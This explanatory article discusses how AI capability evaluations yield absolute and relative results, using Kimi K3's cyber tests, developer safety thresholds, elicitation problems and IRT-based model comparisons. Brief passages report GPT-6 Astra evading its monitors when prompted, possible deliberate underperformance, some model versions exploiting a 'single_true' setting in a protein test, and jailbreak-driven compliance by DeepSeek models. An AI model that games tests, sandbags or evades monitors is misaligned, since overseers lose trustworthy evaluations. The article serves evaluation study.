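# Absolute performance and relative gaps in AI capability evaluations

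## What is the difference between an absolute and a relative capability result?

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do by giving it tasks and scoring how far it gets. The score can support two kinds of result. An absolute result is a finding about what the model can do, measured against a fixed task, a human standard or a threshold. A relative result is a finding about how the model compares with other developers' models. Companies, governments and journalists use both, often citing the same test, and a reader who sees only one can end up much more or less worried than a reader who sees only the other.

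A case from July 2026 shows both kinds of result unusually clearly. On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), and said it would publish those parameters by 27 July. Publication would make K3 an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The leading US models are closed-weight, meaning that users can reach them only through interfaces that the developer controls. A week after K3's release, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, published joint findings on its hacking ability in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

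### One set of tests, two readings

The institutes used two tests. One of them, ExploitBench, is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model starts from a known vulnerability and tries to turn it into a working attack, and the benchmark records how far it gets through a series of stages. The final stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target.

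The other test, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model attempts a multi-step attack. UK AISI built it because the usual exercises, even at expert level, test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines. The simulated company has about 20 machines on four subnetworks. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones. The model starts with access to the network. It must then explore the network, steal credentials, move from machine to machine, compromise the system the company uses to build its software, and finally copy data out of a protected database. UK AISI and CAISI estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. They allowed K3 up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

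The table compares K3 with GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks, and with the leading US models. The US score on ExploitBench and the zero for GLM-5.2 come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The other figures come from the joint assessment.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
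| The Last Ones, full completions | none reported | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Arbitrary code execution (of 41 tasks) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

Comparing the models across each row gives a relative result. K3 performs better than the previous open-weight leader and far worse than the frontier, the most capable models known at that date. K3's own column also shows an absolute result, that K3 completed the whole attack once. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that K3 is "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems", provided that someone directs it to do so and gives it initial access.

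The trade press was split between the relative and the absolute result. The Decoder reported in its headline that K3 trailed by a wide margin, while TechInformed ran the headline *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Both are accurate. The institutes leaned towards the relative reading. The three findings at the top of their report cover how far K3 is below the frontier, its lead over GLM-5.2, and the failure of its safeguards to stop it attempting attacks. The completed attack appears only further down, in the details on the range.

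Both readings are less certain than their headlines suggest. The institutes note that the range has no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, and that its designers deliberately left a path through. The absolute claim therefore covers only weak networks. One success in ten attempts also gives a very rough estimate of K3's success rate, with an exact 95% binomial interval from below 1% to about 45%. The result is solid evidence that K3 can succeed on the range as built, but it would be a guess to say that K3 does so a tenth of the time.

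The relative figures have a different weakness. As TechInformed pointed out, the 32 steps are not equal units of work, and the later ones demand longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Dividing K3's average of 17 steps by the leaders' 28.5 gives 60%, but that ratio is not a meaningful measure of relative capability. It probably overstates K3's relative capability, since the steps that separate it from the leaders are the hard ones. The average also hides the spread between attempts. If it covers the same ten attempts, one reached step 32 and the other nine averaged about 15 steps.

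### Criterion and norm

Educational testing makes the same distinction. In a 1963 article in *American Psychologist*, Robert Glaser separated criterion-referenced measures, which compare a student's performance with a defined standard of proficiency, from norm-referenced measures, which compare it with the performance of other students. A driving test is criterion-referenced because the result doesn't depend on how other candidates did, while a class ranking is norm-referenced. Glaser objected that norm-referenced measures show that one student is more proficient than another without showing how proficient either of them is. For example, the top student in a weak class may still be unable to do long division.

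Absolute results on AI models are criterion-referenced and relative results are norm-referenced, so Glaser's complaint applies here too. Suppose the institutes had published only the order of finish, with the US models first, K3 next and GLM-5.2 last. A hospital's network administrator could not learn from that order whether K3 threatens the hospital, because all of the models might be harmless or all of them dangerous. The administrator does learn something from the fact that K3 completed the attack. But an official who wants to know whether Chinese developers are catching up learns little from K3 finishing the range once. The official also needs to know which other models had finished it, how often and how long before.

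A relative result can also stop being true when someone else releases a model. GLM-5.2 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June 2026 but no longer was by late July, though it still reached step 11 on average. An absolute result stays true of the model under the conditions of the test, although it may become less important. K3's completion of the range is already less remarkable than it would have been at the start of the year, because four closed-weight models had solved it first.

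The conditions of the test matter because a model's score depends on elicitation: the prompts, tools, computing budget and effort that evaluators use to bring out its best performance. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, UK AISI ran seven models with varying budgets on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the computing budget, so multiplying the budget by a given factor produced a similar gain each time, and UK AISI saw no plateau. A failure at 100 million tokens is therefore weaker evidence of inability than it may seem. A success is stronger evidence, because one completed attack proves that the model can complete it.

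Giving every model the same budget only partly solves this problem for relative results, because two models can take the same test without having the same chance to do well on it. For the K3 assessment, the institutes switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure the most those models could do, and the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the institutes to a selection of their usual tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier comparison of open and closed models, UK AISI acknowledged that it had probably slightly underestimated the open models because it had made no special effort to tune its setup to them.

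### Compared with what?

A relative capability result is incomplete without a named comparator. AI evaluations use at least four comparators, and a claim that a model is "ahead" or "behind" can mean something different with each.

In the strict sense, a relative result compares a model with other developers' models, as in the K3 table. Evaluators can express the difference as a gap in scores or as a lag, the time between the release of a leading model and that of a follower that performs about as well. Shortly before it tested K3, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

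Human experts are a second comparator. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, relies on them heavily. To test scientific knowledge, the institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in biology and a similar number in chemistry, and had people with doctorates or equivalent experience answer them. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models had beaten the biology baseline by about 60%, for a score of roughly 61%. The comparison is relative in its arithmetic, but it works as an absolute result because expert performance doesn't change much between model releases. Human baselines can still be inaccurate, because they depend on which experts the evaluators recruited and because some are estimates, such as the 20 hours for The Last Ones.

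A third comparison is between the model and the tools people already have. UK AISI asked non-experts to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and some with only the internet. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so the factor does not apply to the probability itself. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about 54% in the other group. This kind of study comes closest to measuring what the model adds to the danger, but its baseline changes over time. Once a capable open-weight model is free to download, it becomes one of the existing tools, and the next model will seem to add less even if it can do more.

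The Last Ones has no defenders, so a score on it can't show how a model's ability compares with theirs or whether its attacks would work against a particular target. Whether an attack works depends on who is watching the network and how well they have secured it, so the same model might take over a small firm's machines but fail against a bank. Defenders also improve, partly by using AI models themselves, so the harm a model could do can fall even if its absolute ability stays the same.

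The four comparisons can give different results for the same model and all be correct. On cyber tasks, K3 is behind the leading US models but ahead of every earlier open-weight model that the institutes tested. It once completed a simulated task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its performance against a live security team is unknown.

### Who reports which kind of result

Developers are usually the first to report results for a new model. Many publish a system card, which describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they applied. System cards tend to mix absolute and relative results. A safety section may compare the model with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that the developer set in advance as triggers for stronger safeguards, while the benchmark tables compare it with rival models. Announcements tend to emphasize relative results. For example, Moonshot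 AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* introduced K3 as the first open model of its size in the world, with "frontier performance" in coding, knowledge work and reasoning.

Public leaderboards are almost purely relative. On Arena, people vote between model outputs without knowing which model produced them, and the site ranks the models by those votes. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers there preferred K3 to every leading US model for front-end coding, which means building the part of a website that users see. Those votes don't show whether the preferred websites worked. K3 also tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's broader text ranking. A week after these rankings came out, the joint assessment put K3 far behind the US leaders in cyber. A relative result therefore needs to specify the skill being compared as well as the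 comparator, since "China has caught up" could be a fair summary of the Arena rankings but not of the cyber results.

Independent evaluators' results tend to be closer to absolute than relative. The best-known evaluator, the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. UK AISI applied METR's method to its own cyber tasks.

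UK AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, and it wrote in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it did not intend to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers". Its later study of open-weight models did name individual models and measured how far apart they were in time. AISI's reason for measuring this relative gap was an absolute concern, that cyber defenders need to know how long they have before today's best capabilities become available without safeguards.

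CAISI's tasks include comparing countries. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, and recently changed its name after an order that federal agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". Its task list, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, includes evaluating capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Those evaluations call for absolute results. The list also includes assessing the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary SI systems", the adoption of foreign systems, and "the state of international SI competition", which is relative by definition. In slides from March 2026, NIST listed tracking the competition with China as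 one of the center's focus areas.

The center's September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek fits that second task. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the center ran three DeepSeek models and four US models on 19 benchmarks, and that the best US model won on almost every one, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. Even in this evaluation, some findings are meaningful without a comparison. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards. The US reference models complied with 8%, but the 94% would concern anyone building a product on DeepSeek regardless of the US figure.

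The US center may now publish fewer such results. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, although it has still issued guidance for developers (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, ABC News, 2026). UK AISI said it would run K3 through the same tests as the other open-weight models once Moonshot released the weights. Moonshot has released them, but the institute's list of publications, *Updates on AISI's work*, shows no such evaluation up to late October 2026.

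## How do evaluators establish what a model can do in absolute terms?

Evaluators usually base the fixed standard for a dangerous capability on an account of how a disaster could happen. They turn the feared harm into a capability threshold, choose tests that should reveal whether a model has reached it, and then decide what the scores mean. Interpreting the scores takes much more judgement than a reader might assume from a published percentage.

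### From a feared harm to a test

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a procedure broadly shared by the large developers that belong to the Forum. They consult specialists, write scenarios in which a model contributes to severe harm, and look for bottlenecks, the steps at which most would-be attackers now fail. For example, if biologists believe that novices fail to make weapons because they lack laboratory skills, evaluators test whether a model can supply those skills.

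Each company writes its thresholds into a safety policy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording that three leading developers use. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for cyber, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker) of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems". Hardened systems have strong protections against attack. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

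Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help stronger groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert backing, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In practice, Anthropic treats CB-1 as covering known weapons and CB-2 as covering novel ones.

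None of these definitions refers to another developer's model, so a model can meet them while trailing its rivals. OpenAI's High level for biology is defined by how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, so newly released models don't raise the baseline.

The easiest way to test a model against a threshold is to compare it with one the company has already judged. In July 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than its earlier Mythos 5, so it treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. This comparison leads to an absolute conclusion, which is only as sound as the judgement on the earlier model. When a new model is too capable for this method, the Forum's members test for specific bottlenecks or simulate a large part of the threat from beginning to end.

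### How OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took less than a month to settle its judgement on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to have them.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. But OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that contamination may have inflated the score, because Astra may have learned about these vulnerabilities in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to take control. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 vulnerabilities that became public after Astra's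 training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days.

Tests on real software came closer to the wording of the threshold. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, then supervised without offering ideas. Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. The experts realised that the browser build they had used lacked some protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also attacked the core of a hardened operating system, going from an ordinary user's account to full control in less than 12 hours.

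Outside testing produced more mixed results. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems but doesn't specify how many, and the company has described only two such successes in any detail. Its conclusion is an inference from a few cases to a wider class, which is much less exact than a measurement. It is still a reasonable basis for adding safeguards, since waiting for attacks on many systems would delay them.

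### Expert scores and expert opinions in biology

Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, so companies test related skills and compare the model with human experts. OpenAI uses four tests for its High level in biology. For three of them, it sets the threshold at about the 80th percentile of the experts who took the test. The fourth tests tacit knowledge (know-how learned through lab work), and its threshold is the score that the experts' most common answers would earn.

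| Test | Experts tested | Bar | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, 108 questions | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | not stated | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Astra clears the bar on the tacit-knowledge test only when refusals are counted this way. The bars are also rough, because with 12 experts the 80th percentile depends on how well the best two or three happened to do. OpenAI concluded from these results that it should, as a precaution, treat Astra as High, but noted that studies in real laboratories might change that conclusion.

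Thresholds for expert-level danger are harder to set because there may be no human performance to use as a reference. For its Critical level in biology, OpenAI relied on four prediction tasks, such as forecasting how mutations change a protein's function. It set three of the thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that choosing them was difficult. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tasks.

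Anthropic's judgements on CB-2 depend even more on opinion. In the June 2026 *Claude Fable 5* system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which sounds a lot like the definition of CB-2. Anthropic had already addressed this tension in April, when, as Anterola and colleagues report, it said that on a literal reading of the threshold "many models already" gave significant help towards novel weapons, and that this reading missed the risks the policy was about. Anthropic was judging its models by what it had meant the threshold to cover, which outsiders can't check.

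The same question came up in September with Anthropic's next model. The *System Card* (2026) covers two versions, Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 with fewer safeguards. Anthropic again concluded that the model did not reach CB-2. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence thin. The human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and Anthropic had disclosed no independent check.

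### Four ways to give a score meaning

A score of 60% means little unless readers know what passing the test would show about a model's real-world abilities. One solution is to sort tasks by the human experience they require. UK AISI uses four levels for its cyber tasks: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, solved 73% of the expert tasks. Such a result is easy to understand, but it can lead readers to equate the model with an expert, even though a model can solve expert tasks without having an expert's other skills.

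METR's time horizon replaces the levels with a continuous scale. METR estimates how long each task takes skilled people, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success, which is why people call h the 50% time horizon. Evaluators can use this scale to compare models released years apart on very different tasks. It relies on human time being a good guide to difficulty for a model, which is less true of tasks that are long because they are tedious than of those that are long because they are hard.

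Evaluators can also test whether a model completes a whole attack chain, as in "The Last Ones". This is much harder than completing the steps separately. A model with a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps would finish all of them only 19% of the time if it could not recover from mistakes. Full completion therefore shows that the model can carry out an entire attack, which single-skill tests can't show.

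Controlled trials measure what people achieve with a model's help. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises an Anthropic trial in which participants in groups of 8 to 10 had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. In trials that Anthropic scored on written protocols, people with Claude Opus 4 did 1.82 times as well as the control group, and those with Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well, just below the factor of two that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals for these small samples, so the increase may be noise.

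Plans and protocols are only documents, whereas a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, had 153 novices do the work in a laboratory. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. A model helped non-experts a great deal in UK AISI's study of written protocols, so the trial's result suggests that written advice doesn't easily translate into laboratory work.

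The trial is weaker evidence of safety than the two percentages suggest. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly four people succeeded in one and five in the other. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the success rates then runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models might have cut success by four-fifths or nearly tripled it. The participants also used models from mid-2025, so the result doesn't establish how much the models of late 2026 would help a novice. The trial is mainly useful as a warning against inferring laboratory ability directly from scores on written questions.

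### When the score misleads

Companies usually treat a score as a lower bound on ability, since better elicitation might raise it. OpenAI described its results for Astra this way. A score can be far below what the model can do. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes cyber tests that Meta had used to rule out dangerous capabilities. When other researchers repeated them with better elicitation, performance on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised its score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one.

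Under-elicitation matters most when a company uses a low score as reassurance. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raises this problem with a task in which the model designs RNA sequences. Anthropic gave the model a million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants had two to three hours at a cost of perhaps $150 to $250 an hour. Anthropic could cheaply check whether the small token budget held down the model's score by running the task at several larger budgets and publishing the results.

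A model might also underperform on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could do this on tests without being detected. This weakens the case for relying on a low score, although it doesn't show that Astra underperforms unprompted.

Scores can also be too high, so a score is a safe lower bound only if the model got it by using the ability being tested. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some intermediate versions of the model inferred that exactly one would, because a setting in the test environment had a name containing "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test.

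A saturated test, on which leading models score close to the maximum, can still show that a model has the tested skill, but it can't show how far beyond that skill the model goes or rule out more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI retired both of the tests it had used for its High cyber level for this reason, and is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table. Companies sometimes keep using saturated tests anyway. Stein-Perlman notes that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it called one of its biology tests saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger, but then reported for its next models only that they were below the test's threshold.

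Even with good elicitation and hard tasks, the result can depend heavily on the scoring rule. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on the rule.

The formula for the time horizon shows how this can happen. If β is 1, the horizon equals the length of a task multiplied by the odds of success on it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model attempts many eight-hour tasks. A success rate of 60% gives a horizon of 12 hours, 90% gives 72 hours, and 97% gives about 260 hours. Once a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, rescoring seven in a hundred attempts from failure to success can therefore more than triple its horizon. A policy that required stronger safeguards at a horizon of 40 hours would apply to GPT-5.6 Sol under only two of METR's three rules.

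### Could expected harm give everyone the same threshold?

Better tests won't help much if nobody knows what result would count as dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

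The thresholds also differ in kind. OpenAI's cyber levels depend on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model adds expected harm "at severe scale", so the same model could cross one and not the other. In April 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cyber and added safeguards under its policy. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones, fully completing it in six of ten attempts against two for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

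Anterola and colleagues propose putting such thresholds on a common scale by estimating expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability of success and the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it. For example, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2% success rate and $1 million of damage per success give an expected harm of $20 million. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the total becomes $60 million, of which AI added $40 million. A further multiplier accounts for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for open access through a public interface, lower for access restricted to vetted users, and possibly above 1 for open-weight models.

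Anterola and colleagues estimate that, on their central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to a baseline of roughly $500 billion in cybercrime losses. Restricted access would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the added harm down to $1 billion. They stress that many of the inputs are their own guesses. The baseline could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they assumed that AI gives defenders no help. The estimate supports their broad claim that public access would add more than $1 billion in harm, since even the lowest baseline puts the figure well above that. They concede that the estimate can't settle whether access for vetted users would be safe enough.

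Anterola and colleagues' proposed minimum threshold for cyber doesn't come from this calculation, and they say it would stand even if the dollar figures changed. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once its rate of full completion on The Last Ones was distinguishable from zero, with a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and a number of attempts set in advance. To avoid depending on one lucky run, they require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero. But that requirement adds nothing, because a single success always puts the lower end above zero, so Kimi K3's one completion in ten attempts would be enough. A rule that guarded against luck would need a minimum rate, such as 5%, and they avoided choosing one because any particular value would be harder to defend.

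The test also covers only part of the harm they estimate. About 73% of the $68 billion comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware. None of these requires the ability to take over a corporate network unaided, so a model could add a lot of expected harm without finishing the range.

The evaluators could not set a threshold for biological attacks. They divide an attack into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection, and multiply the probabilities of success at each stage. Models already help a great deal with planning, but acquiring materials, preparing the agent and spreading it also require physical resources and practical skill. Low probabilities at those stages keep the overall chance of success low even if planning becomes perfect. This is only partly reassuring, because doubling the probability at any one stage still doubles the overall chance.

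Cyber estimates can draw on breach reports and simulated attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost nothing to check an estimate against. Anterola and colleagues also found no biology test that was unsaturated, validated across companies and broad enough to cover the whole chain. Their proposed threshold would apply when experts estimated that AI substantially raised the chance of success at the physical stages. No one has yet published such estimates in a form that all the companies could use.

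## How is the gap between developers measured?

Most published comparisons measure the gap between two developers' models by rank, percentage points on a test, the odds of solving a task, or months of lag. Two models can look close in one of these units and far apart in another. Comparing models avoids having to decide how much ability is dangerous, which setting a threshold requires.

### Ranks and percentage points

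In October 2026, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence wrote that the best Chinese models trailed their US rivals by 3%, a record low. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), the figure came from LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and other tasks. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and ranked sixth in the world, while Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

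A model's rank shows how many other models did better, but not by how much. Rank also depends on how developers schedule their releases. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* describes a hypothetical company with a far stronger unreleased model. If the company releases it all at once, every rival drops one place, but if it releases the same progress as 100 small upgrades, a rival can drop 100 places while being exactly as far behind.

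The difference in score between neighbouring ranks is also often within measurement error. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a capability score of 149.9, with an uncertainty interval of about 147 to 153, and xAI's Grok 4 a score of 147.4, with an interval of about 145 to 150. The intervals overlap, so the true order could be the reverse.

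A gap in percentage points can look small or large depending on what it is compared with. The analyst's 3% is the 2.3-point difference divided by 83.4. But DeepSeek's model also missed 14% more points than Anthropic's (18.9 against 16.6). Both calculations are correct, and they differ so much because both scores are near the top of the scale, where there is little room for a gap in points. Points on different tests also aren't comparable. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the leading US model at 65 and the leading Chinese model at 47 on an index by the company Artificial Analysis. That 18-point gap is about eight times the 2.3-point gap from October, but it doesn't mean that the Chinese developers had fallen eight times as far behind.

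### Odds, and the model behind CAISI's scores

CAISI avoids the ceiling by measuring gaps in odds. Its method comes from item response theory (IRT), a statistical model that uses right and wrong answers to estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. In its May evaluation of the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated 35 AI models as the test-takers and the tasks in 16 benchmarks as the questions.

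CAISI chose the simplest version of IRT, which has one parameter per task. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance. Dividing p by 1 − p gives the odds of success:

p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ)

If models A and B attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds is

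e^(θA − δ) / e^(θB − δ) = e^(θA − θB)

The difficulty δ cancels out, so if the formula is right, A's odds exceed B's by the same factor on every task, and that factor describes the whole gap between them.

CAISI converts θ into points so that a 400-point difference means tenfold odds. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so the 460-point gap means the odds differ by a factor of 10^(460/400), or about 14. Each score has a 95% margin of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the gap is about 40 points, and the factor lies between roughly 11 and 18.

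The table shows what 14-fold odds mean for tasks of different difficulty.

| V4 Pro solves | GPT-5.5 would solve | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 12% | 11 |
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 1 |

The difference in capability is the same in every row, but the gap in scores is 51 points on one set of tasks and 9 on another. Someone who wanted the two models to look similar could choose easy or extremely hard tasks.

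A 400-point gap means tenfold odds of solving a task, which would raise a success rate of 10% to 53%, or 50% to 91%. The Decoder confused odds with probability when it captioned a CAISI chart, describing 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task. Such a jump is impossible for any task the weaker model already solves more than 10% of the time.

CAISI's own benchmark results seem at first to contradict the factor of 14. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and V4 Pro 32%, an odds ratio of about 5. The ratio is between 4 and 5 on PortBench, where models rewrite programs in another language, and on ARC-AGI-2's abstract puzzles. It is only 1.5 on SWE-Bench Verified's software problems and 1.3 on FrontierScience.

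Part of the discrepancy comes from averaging. Suppose V4 Pro solves half the tasks in a benchmark 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, for an average of 50%. By the table, GPT-5.5 would average 80%. The odds ratio between the averages is 4, although it is 14 on every task. So the ratios of 4 and 5 are compatible with CAISI's estimate. The ratios of 1.3 and 1.5 are much harder to explain this way, unless nearly all the tasks in those benchmarks are far too easy or far too hard for both models. More likely, the gap differs between kinds of task, and the factor of 14 is a compromise between them.

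IRT can also compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests overlap enough. A plain average would penalise a model that had attempted only hard tasks. In simulations, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) found that plain averages can fail badly when many results are missing and tasks vary widely in difficulty. CAISI used IRT this way for V4 Pro, which attempted only some of the tasks in CTF-Archive-Diamond. The 32% is an IRT estimate for the full set.

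### A scale without a zero

CAISI could add 1,000 to every model's score and every task's difficulty without changing any prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between score and difficulty. GPT-5.5 would then have 2260 and V4 Pro 1800, which changes the ratio of their scores, so dividing 1260 by 800 doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is 1.6 times as capable. The scores show where models stand relative to one another, and a score of 1260 doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

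Readers can interpret a score in absolute terms once the scale includes tasks whose real-world significance they know. If taking over a small, weakly defended company network had a difficulty of 800, V4 Pro would have an even chance of doing it and GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Anyone could then judge how dangerous a new model is from its score.

Without such a link, evaluators need to report the tasks separately. UK AISI and CAISI did so for Kimi K3, giving both an IRT score for cyber and the result of the simulated attack. K3's IRT score had a wider interval than other models' scores because it came from ExploitBench alone.

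### The Epoch Capabilities Index and preference leaderboards

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt to put AI models from different years on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They used each model's overall score on a benchmark, because the answers to individual questions are often unavailable. Their formula gives each benchmark a slope α as well as a difficulty D, and C stands for the model's capability:

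expected score = σ(α(C − D))

A benchmark's slope controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. This ten-point increase multiplies the odds by about 2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. Allowing each benchmark its own slope helps the ECI fit a wide variety of benchmarks, but it also means that no single odds ratio describes the gap between two models.

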